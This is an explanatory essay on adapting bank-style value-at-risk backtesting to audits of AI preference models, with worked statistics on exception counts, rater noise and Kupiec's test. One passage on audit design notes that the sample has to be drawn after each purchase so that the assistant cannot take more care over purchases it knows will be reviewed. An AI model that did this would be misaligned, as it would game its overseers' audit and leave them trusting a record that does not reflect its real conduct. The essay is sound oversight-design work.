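# Backtesting learned preference models the way banks backtest value at risk

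## Value at risk, preference models and what it means for either to be adequate

A backtest compares forecasts with the outcomes that followed. Banks with large trading businesses run one every day. A model forecasts how much the bank could lose by the next evening, and that evening's accounts show what it gained or lost. Supervisors count the days when the loss exceeded the forecast, and a bank with too many such days has to hold more capital.

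An AI assistant that books travel, pays invoices or edits code for someone needs to predict what that person would want. A learned preference model can make this prediction without asking the person each time. The model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later when the person's wishes change or the assistant takes on new work. Whether backtesting as banks do it could catch these failures depends on how closely preference models resemble value-at-risk models.

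### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005), a US Federal Reserve survey, gives the example of a bank that reports a 1% one-day VaR of $10 million. The bank is forecasting that it will lose more than $10 million on 1% of days, or two or three days in a year of about 250 trading days.

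Mathematically, VaR is a quantile, a cut-off point in a probability distribution. Write F(x) for the probability that the coming day's result is x or worse, given what the bank holds and what markets are doing. Then

VaR(1%) = −F⁻¹(0.01)

where the minus sign turns a loss into a positive number of dollars. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $4.3 million. The worst 1% of days begin 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so VaR is about $10 million. The figure gives no hint of how bad the bad days are. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $300 million each count as one day beyond the forecast.

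If the model reports as its 1% VaR a loss that the bank will in fact exceed on 3% of days, the cut-off moves in to 1.88 standard deviations and the reported VaR drops to about $8.1 million. By Campbell's calculation, this error of two percentage points would make the capital requirement 20% too small.

Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on common rules, proposed a fixed formula for how much capital a bank must hold against trading risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee's 1995 proposal let them, according to an overview from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. Since 1998 the requirement has risen and fallen with the VaR that the bank itself reports, so a bank saves money when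 the model it builds and runs shows little risk.

There is evidence that this temptation is real. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large banks between 2002 and 2013 and found that losses exceeded the reported VaR more often in the quarter after a bank's equity capital had fallen. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that less-capitalised banks tend to choose less conservative modelling methods. Sometimes the motive is less clear. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row and then changed to a new VaR model, which appeared to halve the figure. The bank soon discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and went back to the old one, as the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* recounts. An outside checker who gains nothing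 from a low figure can count how often losses exceed the forecast without having to decide whether the bank under-reported its risk deliberately or by mistake.

The Basel Committee's current rulebook, *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), requires a bank to get its supervisor's approval to use its own model. The bank must also compute the standardised approach, the regulator's fixed formula, which indicates the fallback requirement for trading desks whose models fail. Capital requirements now depend on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond VaR, but the backtest still uses VaR.

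### Preference models

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. A preference model is a learned model that predicts what the principal would choose, approve of or rate highly. Most of the research concerns one kind, the reward model, which developers use to train or steer another model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r.

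People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the training data consists mostly of pairs in which somebody has marked the better answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose an assistant has drafted two replies to a late supplier, a blunt one (A) that scores 2.0 and a friendly one (B) that scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that the principal prefers the blunt reply is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form given in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice.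 Here the penalty is 0.20 if the principal picks the blunt reply and 1.70 if they pick the friendly one.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the 82% unchanged, so nobody can tell from a score of 2.0 alone whether the principal would be content with the blunt reply or would reject both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, make the same point about the training objective, and note that developers who have absolute ratings can fit a model to those directly. This complicates the comparison with banking. A VaR of $10 million is an absolute forecast, which tomorrow's loss either exceeds or does not. A model that only ranks replies needs a further step before anyone can test it in this way.

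Adequacy also depends on whose preferences the model has learned. Reward models commonly pool the judgments of many annotators, while the principal may be one person with particular tastes. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers. Their predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the ratings themselves, since trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. The paper concludes that the user for whom the system personalises an answer should ideally judge it.

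Developers use preference models both in training and at run time. In training, the reward model scores what a language model writes, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. At run time, a preference model predicts whether the principal would approve of what an AI is about to do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model to predict whether a user would let an agent share a given piece of personal data with a given tool. They asked 205 people to train an imagined assistant across scenarios in health, finance, entertainment and other areas. The model combined each person's past answers with those of similar people. It predicted the permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high. With no history of the person's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history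 of one to four queries raised that by 10.8%.

### Accurate once, accurate now, good enough

Someone who says that a preference model "works" could mean any of three things:

- *Accuracy at build*: when its makers finished it, the model predicted well on held-out data, meaning examples that they had kept out of training.
- *Accuracy in use*: the model predicts well now, on the decisions for which the AI relies on it.
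- *Adequacy*: the model predicts well enough for the authority that the AI has been given.

Wu and colleagues report 85.1% accuracy, measured when the model was built. The figure is based on what people said they would choose in imagined scenarios, and users may choose differently when a real credit card is involved. Even if the accuracy held in real use, it would not settle whether the model is adequate. About 15 in every 100 permission decisions would go against the user's wishes, which may be tolerable when the data is a seat preference but surely not when it is a passport number.

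The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one job and costly in another. If a model wrongly predicts the principal's approval in 2% of cases, an AI that relies on it to answer 500 meeting invitations a month will accept ten that the principal didn't want. If the AI uses the same model to approve 500 supplier payments averaging $4,000, it will send about $40,000 that the principal would have withheld.

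Nor does a high percentage settle much by itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A model that answered "yes" to every prompt would agree with those users 97% of the time and would never stop anything. (Anthropic's own replacement for the prompts is a classifier that looks for dangerous actions, so it is a safety filter more than a preference model.)

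Banking rules largely settle how accurate a value-at-risk model must be in use to count as adequate. Supervisors have specified that the model is used to set capital and that losses should stay within its forecast on 99% of days. Nobody has set a comparable standard for an AI that pays invoices, so the principal, or whoever deploys the AI, would have to decide what error rate is acceptable for that job before counting the errors.

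### What a benchmark measures

Developers mostly judge reward models by benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is relevant here because it concerns individual users. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer guided by the list and another that deliberately avoided what was on it. Human annotators rated the second kind between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's own criteria. A reward model gets an item right when it ranks the answer that fits the user above the other.

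Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, scored highest, with 75.94% in the lifestyle and personal development category. The main test did not give the reward models the user's history. When Ma and colleagues added the history directly to the input, performance fell. It recovered when a separate component first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

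This is careful work, but it measures only accuracy at build. Each user contributes a single question, so the score cannot be used to estimate how often a model errs for any one principal. The questions are about arts, lifestyle and society, so the score is not evidence of whether the same model can predict a finance director's view of a contract. Rerunning the benchmark on the same model in a year will give essentially the same result, whatever has happened to the principal in the meantime.

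A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts something beyond itself, and benchmark makers have tested for this with mixed results. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of 113 reward models with how well each picked the best of 16 candidate answers on other tasks, and found a strong correlation of 0.87. When they used 17 reward models to train a language model, the scores predicted the results much less well. Models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top scorers helped little because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for this use. Ma and colleagues are more confident in their own benchmark, which did outperform its rivals, but its rank correlation with later performance was 0.26 for picking answers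 and 0.37 for training, and with only six reward models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the literature on reasoning. They find that accuracy scores may not match performance in use, and that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the material changes. Such changes are routine for a deployed assistant.

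### What a backtest measures

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the procedure in its simplest form. The bank records its forecast, then checks whether it covered the day's trading result. Over 200 trading days, a 99% forecast should cover 198 results on average and miss two. Each miss is called an exception, and the supervisor compares the number of exceptions with the expected number. The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 text as superseded, but the current rules still use this comparison.

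Finance also uses "backtesting" to mean running a strategy on old data to see how it would have done. Supervisory backtesting is stricter because the forecast is made before the outcome occurs, so nobody can tune the model to fit that outcome.

Applied to an AI, the procedure would require the preference model to record, before each action, a level that the principal's later rating should almost never fall below. The principal would then rate a sample of actions, selected by a rule fixed in advance, and someone would count the ratings that fell below the recorded level. Unlike a benchmark, this count is based on the AI's own principal and the decisions the AI actually makes, and it changes when the principal does. It is also noisy and slow, requiring months of outcomes where a benchmark takes an afternoon. In 1996 the Basel Committee acknowledged that such counts have limited power to distinguish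 an accurate model from an inaccurate one, but adopted them because it considered them better than supervisors' judgment alone.

### Published work on the analogy

By December 2026, a search had found no published proposal to backtest preference models the way banks backtest value at risk (VaR). It returned only finance papers, such as *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025), which covers the standard tests for VaR forecasts. The search was narrow, and a similar scheme may exist under another name.

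The closest AI work covers only parts of this procedure. *Personalized RewardBench* tests predictions about individuals, but only once, and Wu and colleagues predict approvals at the moment of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should stop and ask, and that adjusts as their wishes change. But a model can keep learning from its mistakes without leaving a record of whether it made them more often than it should have. None of these systems, as described, combines an error rate declared in advance with a count of misses and a consequence for the AI's authority if there are too many. Banks have decades of experience with that combination, but the case for applying it to preference models still rests on analogy, with no field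 trial to support it.

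## What counts as an exception

### The bank's hit sequence

Write VaR(t) for a bank's forecast for day t and L(t) for its loss that day, with a profit as a negative loss. The backtest turns each day into a single digit:

I(t) = 1 if L(t) > VaR(t), and 0 otherwise

The hit sequence has one digit for each day of the test period: 1 if the day's loss exceeded the VaR forecast, which counts as an exception, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of $10 million for each of five days. Over those days it makes $2 million, loses $11 million, loses $10 million, makes $4 million and loses $3 million. Its hit sequence is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The $10 million loss is not an exception because it only equals the forecast. If a 99% VaR model is right, each digit has a 1% chance of being 1, so a year of 250 trading days should contain 2.5 exceptions on average.

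The formula is simple, but a bank can calculate "the loss" in several ways, and the choice changes the count.

### Actual and hypothetical losses

A VaR model estimates how market movements could change the value of a bank's end-of-day positions by the next day. During that next day, traders keep buying and selling and the bank earns fees from customers, so the day's accounts include these results too. In 1996 the Basel Committee acknowledged the objection that such accounts "contaminate" the comparison with the model's estimate.

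Trading during the day tends to make results more variable, so it can add exceptions that the VaR model isn't meant to predict. Fee income is fairly steady, so it offsets losses and can hide exceptions. For example, a bank whose $10 million VaR assumes normally distributed daily results with a standard deviation of $4.3 million would expect 2.5 exceptions a year. With no change in the model's accuracy, steady fees of $1.3 million a day would cut that to about 1.1, while unrelated trading that made nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $2.15 million, would raise it to about 4.7.

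The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the current rulebook, therefore requires two figures. Hypothetical profit and loss revalues the previous day's closing positions at today's prices, as if nobody had traded since. Actual profit and loss includes the day's trading. Both exclude fees and commissions. The bank counts exceptions separately for each figure and uses the larger total, so a bank with four actual and six hypothetical exceptions has six. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says the actual figure is worth keeping because it can show that trading results vary more than VaR suggests, even when the bank has calculated VaR correctly.

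Contaminated data used to be the norm. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read the annual reports of the 200 largest US and international commercial banks and found that under 6% used uncontaminated data in 2005–2008. The banks with clean data averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, against 3.18 for the whole sample. Banks that choose clean data may differ in other ways, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for bank characteristics and market conditions. The Spanish bank La Caixa published both counts, which allows a comparison within a single bank. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with fees and the day's trading included. In 2008 it had five and nine.

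Under the current rules, a day also counts as an exception if either the bank's profit and loss or its VaR is unavailable. Otherwise, a bank could improve its record by withholding the figures for a bad day. The bank must explain every exception in writing, but explaining it does not remove it from the count. A bank may disregard an exception only if the loss came from a risk that the rules treat as unsuitable for modelling, the separate capital it already holds for that risk exceeds the whole day's loss, and the supervisor does not object.

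Even with honest accounts, someone has to decide what the loss was. Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Marking-Aware Sequential VaR Recalibration for Standardized Option Books*, studied portfolios of options, some of which have no usable market price the next day. Dropping those days changes the sample, and using an estimated price changes the measured loss. Zhong and Wu decided in advance to use the contract's own price if there was one, then an estimate from similar contracts, then the nearest available price. An AI whose principal forgets to review a purchase needs a similar rule.

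### Two counterparts for a preference model

Suppose a purchasing assistant orders supplies for a small design firm. The firm's owner is the principal and rates purchases from 0 to 100.

The closest counterpart of VaR is a rating floor. Before each purchase, the assistant records a level q(t) such that the owner's later rating R(t) has a 1% chance of falling below it, given what the assistant knows at the time:

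P(R(t) < q(t)) = 0.01

I(t) = 1 if R(t) < q(t), and 0 otherwise

Floors vary with the purchase, as VaR varies with the portfolio. The assistant might record a floor of 62 for the usual printer toner and 35 for a desk chair, because taste in chairs is hard to predict. A rating of 55 would be an exception for the toner but not for the chair. The exception rate should equal 1%, so too few exceptions are also a fault. An assistant could avoid exceptions entirely by recording a floor of 0 for every purchase, but those floors would be useless.

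A model that produces only scores needs some of the owner's past ratings to turn those scores into floors. Zhong and Wu similarly correct each VaR forecast by the size of the model's recent errors. In their test on S&P 500 options, losses should have exceeded the threshold in 10% of cases, but did so in 17.1% before the correction and 10.6% after it. Zhong and Wu chose 10% for their main study because it yields enough exceptions to check. At 1%, a record of 250 past ratings contains only two or three from the range that matters, so an assistant's early floors would be rough.

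An approval threshold uses a yes-or-no judgment instead of a rating. The assistant estimates the probability p(t) that the owner would approve, buys without asking if p(t) is at least 99%, and otherwise asks. An exception is a purchase that the assistant made without asking and that the owner disapproves of. If the probabilities are right, the expected number of exceptions is the sum of 1 − p(t) over the purchases reviewed. That is 2.5 for 250 purchases at exactly 99%, but only 1.3 if 150 of them are at 99.8% and 100 are at 99%. Because the exception rate should be at most 1%, a year without exceptions is no evidence against the model, and the right check is a one-sided test for too many exceptions.

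Present models may rarely reach 99%. The permission model of Wu and colleagues achieved 94.4% accuracy only by making no prediction in 74.1% of cases. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play a shopping agent's customer and say whether the agent should buy each product in a series automatically, confirm first or not buy. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. An assistant that used a model like this with a 99% threshold would have to ask about most purchases.

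The title of Shimizu and colleagues' paper also points to a possible mistake in wording the review. People can want to approve a purchase first even when the product suits them perfectly, because it was expensive, the sale was final or the description left out something important. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. For an approval threshold, the review should ask "Should the assistant have bought this without checking with you?" If it asks only "Are you happy with this chair?", an owner may say yes and still resent the purchase.

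### Ordinary errors and tied ratings

A preference model's error rate is not its exception rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted which of two answers a user would prefer 72.8% of the time, but the other 27.2% of its predictions were not exceptions. A model that gives one answer a 60% chance of winning should be wrong in 40% of such cases. Similarly, a bank that expects a profit of $1 million and makes $200,000 has missed its forecast but has not exceeded its VaR. Even when the model picked the wrong answer, the user may have been content with it. Accuracy also covers every prediction, while an approval threshold concerns only the actions that the AI went on to take. If the AI wrongly predicts disapproval, it asks an unnecessary question, which is not an exception.

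Some of these errors may come from the human labels rather than the model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model that scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. A separate language model agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on those choices, but in only 34% of the pairs it got wrong both times. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the labels.

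Coarse ratings cause a problem that banks hardly ever face, because profits in dollars and cents rarely tie. Suppose the owner rates purchases from one to five stars, and a perfect model correctly gives a certain kind of purchase a 0.4% chance of one star and a 2.6% chance of two. A floor of two stars produces exceptions 0.4% of the time and a floor of three stars 3% of the time, so no floor gives 1%. Over 250 purchases, the perfect model would average one exception with the lower floor or 7.5 with the higher one.

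A scale of 0 to 100 helps, though less if the owner uses only multiples of ten. Another option is to set the floor at two stars and count each two-star rating as an exception with a probability of 23%, which brings the total rate to 1%. This is statistically sound, but it is hard to explain to an owner why their two-star rating was discarded at random. Asking people to compare instead of rate reduces ties. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), 19.5% of pairs were tied when annotators scored responses separately, and 8.5% when they compared the two directly. But a comparison between two chairs gives no absolute level to set against a floor. For a principal who will only give stars, the approval threshold is probably the better choice.

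### A year of audited purchases

Suppose the assistant makes 5,000 purchases in a year. After every 20, a program picks one at random and asks the owner to review it, so that the year produces 250 audited decisions in order of time. A perfect rating floor would give 2.5 exceptions on average. Consider two possible years:

- *Case A*: seven exceptions, scattered through the year, no two of them adjacent.
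- *Case B*: four exceptions, on audited decisions 101 to 104, and no others.

Case A has nearly three times the expected number of exceptions. Case B has only slightly more than expected, but they came one after another. Audited decisions are about 20 purchases apart, so this run covers roughly 60 purchases, and the assistant probably made other bad purchases in that stretch that nobody reviewed.

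Counting complaints would take the owner less time than a random audit, but it would miss unsatisfactory purchases that the owner didn't notice. Suppose 150 of the 5,000 purchases were unsatisfactory, a rate of 3%, and the owner noticed and complained about 30. The complaint rate would be 0.6%, below the promised 1%, while a random audit would find 7.5 exceptions on average. The number of complaints also depends on how closely people monitor the assistant. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. If the owner complains less in June than in May, the assistant may have improved, or the owner may have been too busy to check as closely.

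Random selection avoids this, as long as the program draws the sample after the purchase, so that the assistant cannot take more care over purchases it knows the owner will review. At three minutes each, 250 reviews take 12.5 hours a year. A one-in-20 sample also has a 95% chance of missing any particular disaster, so the firm still needs a way to complain. It should act on complaints but leave them out of the count.

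Basel's rule that missing figures count as exceptions makes sense because the bank controls its own accounts. By the same reasoning, a purchase for which the assistant failed to record a floor should count as an exception. But the rule would also penalize the assistant when the owner ignores a review request, perhaps because they are on holiday, and five ignored requests would triple a perfect model's expected count. Dropping the missing reviews could also distort the results, since the owner may skip the purchases that are tiresome to think about. The firm could send reminders, then report the count both with the remaining missing reviews as exceptions and without them. If the two counts lead to different conclusions, the audit is inconclusive.

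### When circumstances change before the review

On Monday the assistant orders a $1,200 laptop for a new employee. On Wednesday the employee withdraws, and on Friday the owner rates the purchase 15. Whether this is an exception depends on what the floor was supposed to forecast.

Following banking practice, the firm could ask the owner for two ratings. For a hypothetical rating, the owner sees the order as the assistant placed it, with only the information available on Monday, and judges whether it was right to buy. For an actual rating, the owner judges how the purchase turned out. The assistant records a floor for each rating, and the firm counts exceptions separately and uses the larger total. In banking, hypothetical profit and loss holds the portfolio fixed but lets prices move, because VaR forecasts price movements. The hypothetical rating also holds the owner's information fixed,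 so it tests only whether the model understood the owner's wishes on Monday. It is also hard to give accurately, since an owner with an unwanted laptop may struggle to remember how sensible the purchase seemed.

Ratings can be contaminated too. If a colleague returns the laptop for a refund before Friday, the actual rating reflects the colleague's work as well as the assistant's, much as intraday trading changes a bank's result. General goodwill resembles fee income, because an owner who likes the assistant's cheerful order summaries may add ten points to every rating and so lift some bad purchases above their floors.

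Sometimes the owner's policy changes instead. If the assistant orders ordinary paper on Monday and the firm decides on Thursday to buy only recycled paper, Monday's order was not a mistake when the assistant placed it, but the same order next month would be. A hypothetical rating can distinguish the two orders only if the owner judges Monday's order by Monday's policy.

### What careless ratings do to the count

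Because real exceptions are rare, false ones can outnumber them even at a low error rate. Suppose the owner wrongly marks 2% of satisfactory purchases as exceptions, perhaps by confusing two orders. A perfect model has real exceptions in 1% of decisions, and the owner's mistakes add 2% of the remaining 99%, or 1.98%. The total is 2.98%, or about 7.5 exceptions in 250 decisions instead of 2.5, and two thirds of them are false. A perfect model and a slightly careless owner would typically produce about seven exceptions, as in Case A.

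Owners can also overlook real exceptions. The table gives the expected count in 250 decisions for a perfect model and for one with three times as many real exceptions.

| The owner's reviews | Perfect model (1%) | Poor model (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2% of satisfactory purchases wrongly marked | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Half of real exceptions overlooked | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Both kinds of mistake | 6.2 | 8.6 |

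With both kinds of mistake, the poor model's expected count is only 2.4 higher than the perfect model's, and random variation in a single year could easily mask that difference.

This problem also affects the rating floor, even though the floor forecasts the owner's rating, carelessness included. A model fitted to such ratings would learn to expect some undeserved low ones, and its exception rate would return to 1%. But if about 2% of all ratings are undeserved lows, they make up most of the lowest 1%. The floor would fall to their level, and many purchases that the owner really disliked would no longer count as exceptions.

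### How consistent raters are

The 2% is an assumption. In most research on human raters, the inconsistencies are much larger, though the questions are usually harder than whether a purchase was a mistake.

Different people often disagree, which matters if a firm has several reviewers or hires someone to stand in for the owner. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two experts who compared the same pairs of AI answers disagreed 50.1% of the time. On pairs where experts and ordinary crowdworkers were each unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), any two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. But disagreement on this scale is not inevitable. The nine annotators in *When Consistency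 Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967.

Two annotators can agree on most cases overall and still disagree about which ones are the rare events. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 400 requests was answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap, yet they agreed on almost 98% of the requests. Two reviewers of the assistant's purchases could agree just as often without identifying any of the same exceptions.

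For an assistant with one principal, the important question is how often people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged pairs of answers to their own past queries, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 73.9% of those where they had first called one answer much better. In the other comparisons, some participants may only have changed their judgment to "about the same". In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

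Ratings on a scale are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of pairs in one dataset and 35.7% in another. The higher figure overstates the problem, because more than half of the pairs in that dataset came from prompts that differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. In the most relevant example, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers explain that people have little basis for a preference about a greeting, and the same may be true of a box of staples.

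Other raters are more consistent. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the same pairs again after a delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. This is reassuring for averages but less so for exceptions, because an average change of 0.2 points could mean that one rating in 20 moved from one end of the scale to the other.

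None of these studies measured how often a principal judges a satisfactory action to be a failure. Clear failures are surely easier to judge than two similar answers, so the rate for purchases may be far lower than these figures. But even a 2% rate would triple a perfect model's exception count, and the studies give little reason to assume that a busy owner will stay below that.

### Rating twice

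People can explain choices they never made, so asking the owner to explain each exception may not be a reliable safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice and asked for their reasons. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the choice they had not made.

A second rating, with the first one hidden, is a better check. If each rating independently has a 2% chance of a false mark, and the firm counts only exceptions marked twice, the expected number of false exceptions falls from about 5 to 0.1. The mistakes may not be independent, however, because an owner who misreads an unclear invoice in March may misread it again in April.

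The firm also cannot have the owner rate only the exceptions again, because that would remove false exceptions without finding any the owner had overlooked, and the model's record could only improve. The repeats need to include some purchases that passed, mixed in so that the owner cannot tell them apart from the exceptions. Repeating the seven exceptions in Case A with 43 passes would add 2.5 hours of work. Even if the owner changed none of those 43 verdicts, the true rate of change could be almost 7%, so a check of this size would catch gross carelessness but could not confirm a rate below 2%. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small sets of repeated items, and regard the minimum useful amount as an open question.

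The time between ratings is a compromise, because after an hour the owner remembers the first rating, and after three months the owner's wishes may really have changed. Keswani and colleagues repeated cases both within a session and across sessions up to two weeks apart. A firm could do the same. Changes of verdict within a day are probably noise, but changes that become more common as the gap grows suggest that the owner's preferences are shifting.

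The firm running the assistant will be tempted to blame inconvenient exceptions on careless rating. Basel's narrow rule for disregarding exceptions suggests guarding against this by deciding before the year begins which purchases the owner will rate again and how the second rating will affect the count. The firm should then publish the original and corrected counts together.

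## Testing whether exceptions are too frequent

In Case A, the owner's reviews produced seven exceptions in 250 audited purchases. A perfect rating floor would average 2.5 exceptions, but it could still produce seven by chance. The firm needs to know how often that would happen before it concludes that the model is wrong.

### The distribution of the count

Suppose every audited purchase has the same probability p of being an exception, and the result of one carries no information about the others. The floors can differ from purchase to purchase, provided that each has the same 1% chance of being too high. Independent probabilities multiply, so any particular hit sequence with x exceptions and n − x passes has probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying by the number of sequences that contain exactly x exceptions gives the binomial distribution:

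P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Only one sequence has no exceptions, and its probability is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The 250 sequences with a single exception have a combined probability of 20.5%. By the same calculation, a perfect floor produces seven or more exceptions 1.4% of the time, or about one year in 73.

This calculation needs no assumption about how the owner's ratings are distributed, which Campbell counts as an advantage of tests based on hits. But it assumes that exceptions occur independently, which the Basel Committee called the primary assumption of its count. Auditing one purchase in 20 makes independence more plausible than auditing 250 in a row would, but exceptions can still cluster.

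### Kupiec's test

The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Twenty years later, Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti (2016), in *Testing the test*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, still described it as the most widely used. It compares how probable the record is under the promised exception rate p with how probable it is under the observed rate q = x/n, which is the rate that fits the record best:

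LR = 2[x ln(q/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

LR stands for likelihood ratio. It is zero when the observed exception rate equals the expected rate, and it grows as the observed rate moves further above or below it. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), an accurate model's LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, because the test restricts only one number, the exception rate. LR then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects the model when LR is above 3.84.

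For Case A, q is 7/250, or 2.8%. The first term is 7 × ln(2.8) = 7.21 and the second is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99) = −4.46. They sum to 2.75, and doubling that gives an LR of about 5.50, so the test rejects the model. With six exceptions, LR would be about 3.56 and the model would pass.

Case B has four exceptions and an LR of 0.77, so it passes easily. An accurate model would have an LR at least that high about 38% of the time. The test uses only the total number of exceptions, so it gives the same result for four consecutive exceptions as for four spread across the year.

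Campbell also describes a simpler statistic, z, which divides the difference between the actual and expected counts by its standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)). For 250 audits that is 1.57. A test at the 5% level rejects when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The two tests ought to agree in large samples, but with 250 audits they differ on two of these four counts:

| Exceptions in 250 | LR | Rejects (above 3.84)? | z | Rejects (beyond ±1.96)? |
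|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | Yes | −1.59 | No |
| 4 (Case B) | 0.77 | No | 0.95 | No |
| 6 | 3.56 | No | 2.22 | Yes |
| 7 (Case A) | 5.50 | Yes | 2.86 | Yes |

The disagreement arises because both tests use a smooth curve to approximate a count that can only be a whole number. Lopez, in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the usual critical values may be wrong for samples of this size. Under the binomial distribution, a perfect model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and at least seven in 1.4%. Kupiec's test rejects the model in both cases, so the test's false-alarm rate is 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%.

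A firm with one assistant can avoid the approximation by using the binomial probabilities directly. These also give the one-sided test that an approval threshold needs. If the exception rate is 1%, the probability of six or more exceptions is 4.1%, so six exceptions are enough to reject that rate at the 5% level. Since a count of six passes one reasonable test and fails another, the firm should choose its test before the year begins.

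### Two kinds of error

Any cut-off will reject some accurate models (type 1 errors) and pass some inadequate ones (type 2 errors). A test's power is the probability that it rejects an inadequate model. The Basel Committee's 1996 text gives both error rates for 250 observations. Coverage in this table means the share of outcomes that stay within the forecast, so 97% coverage is an exception rate of 3%.

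| Reject at this many exceptions or more | Accurate models condemned | Models with 98% coverage passed | Models with 97% coverage passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off in the table has low error rates in every column. Rejecting models with five or more exceptions rejects about one accurate model in nine and still passes almost half of those with twice the stated exception rate. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off was adequate and adopted zones with graduated responses instead.

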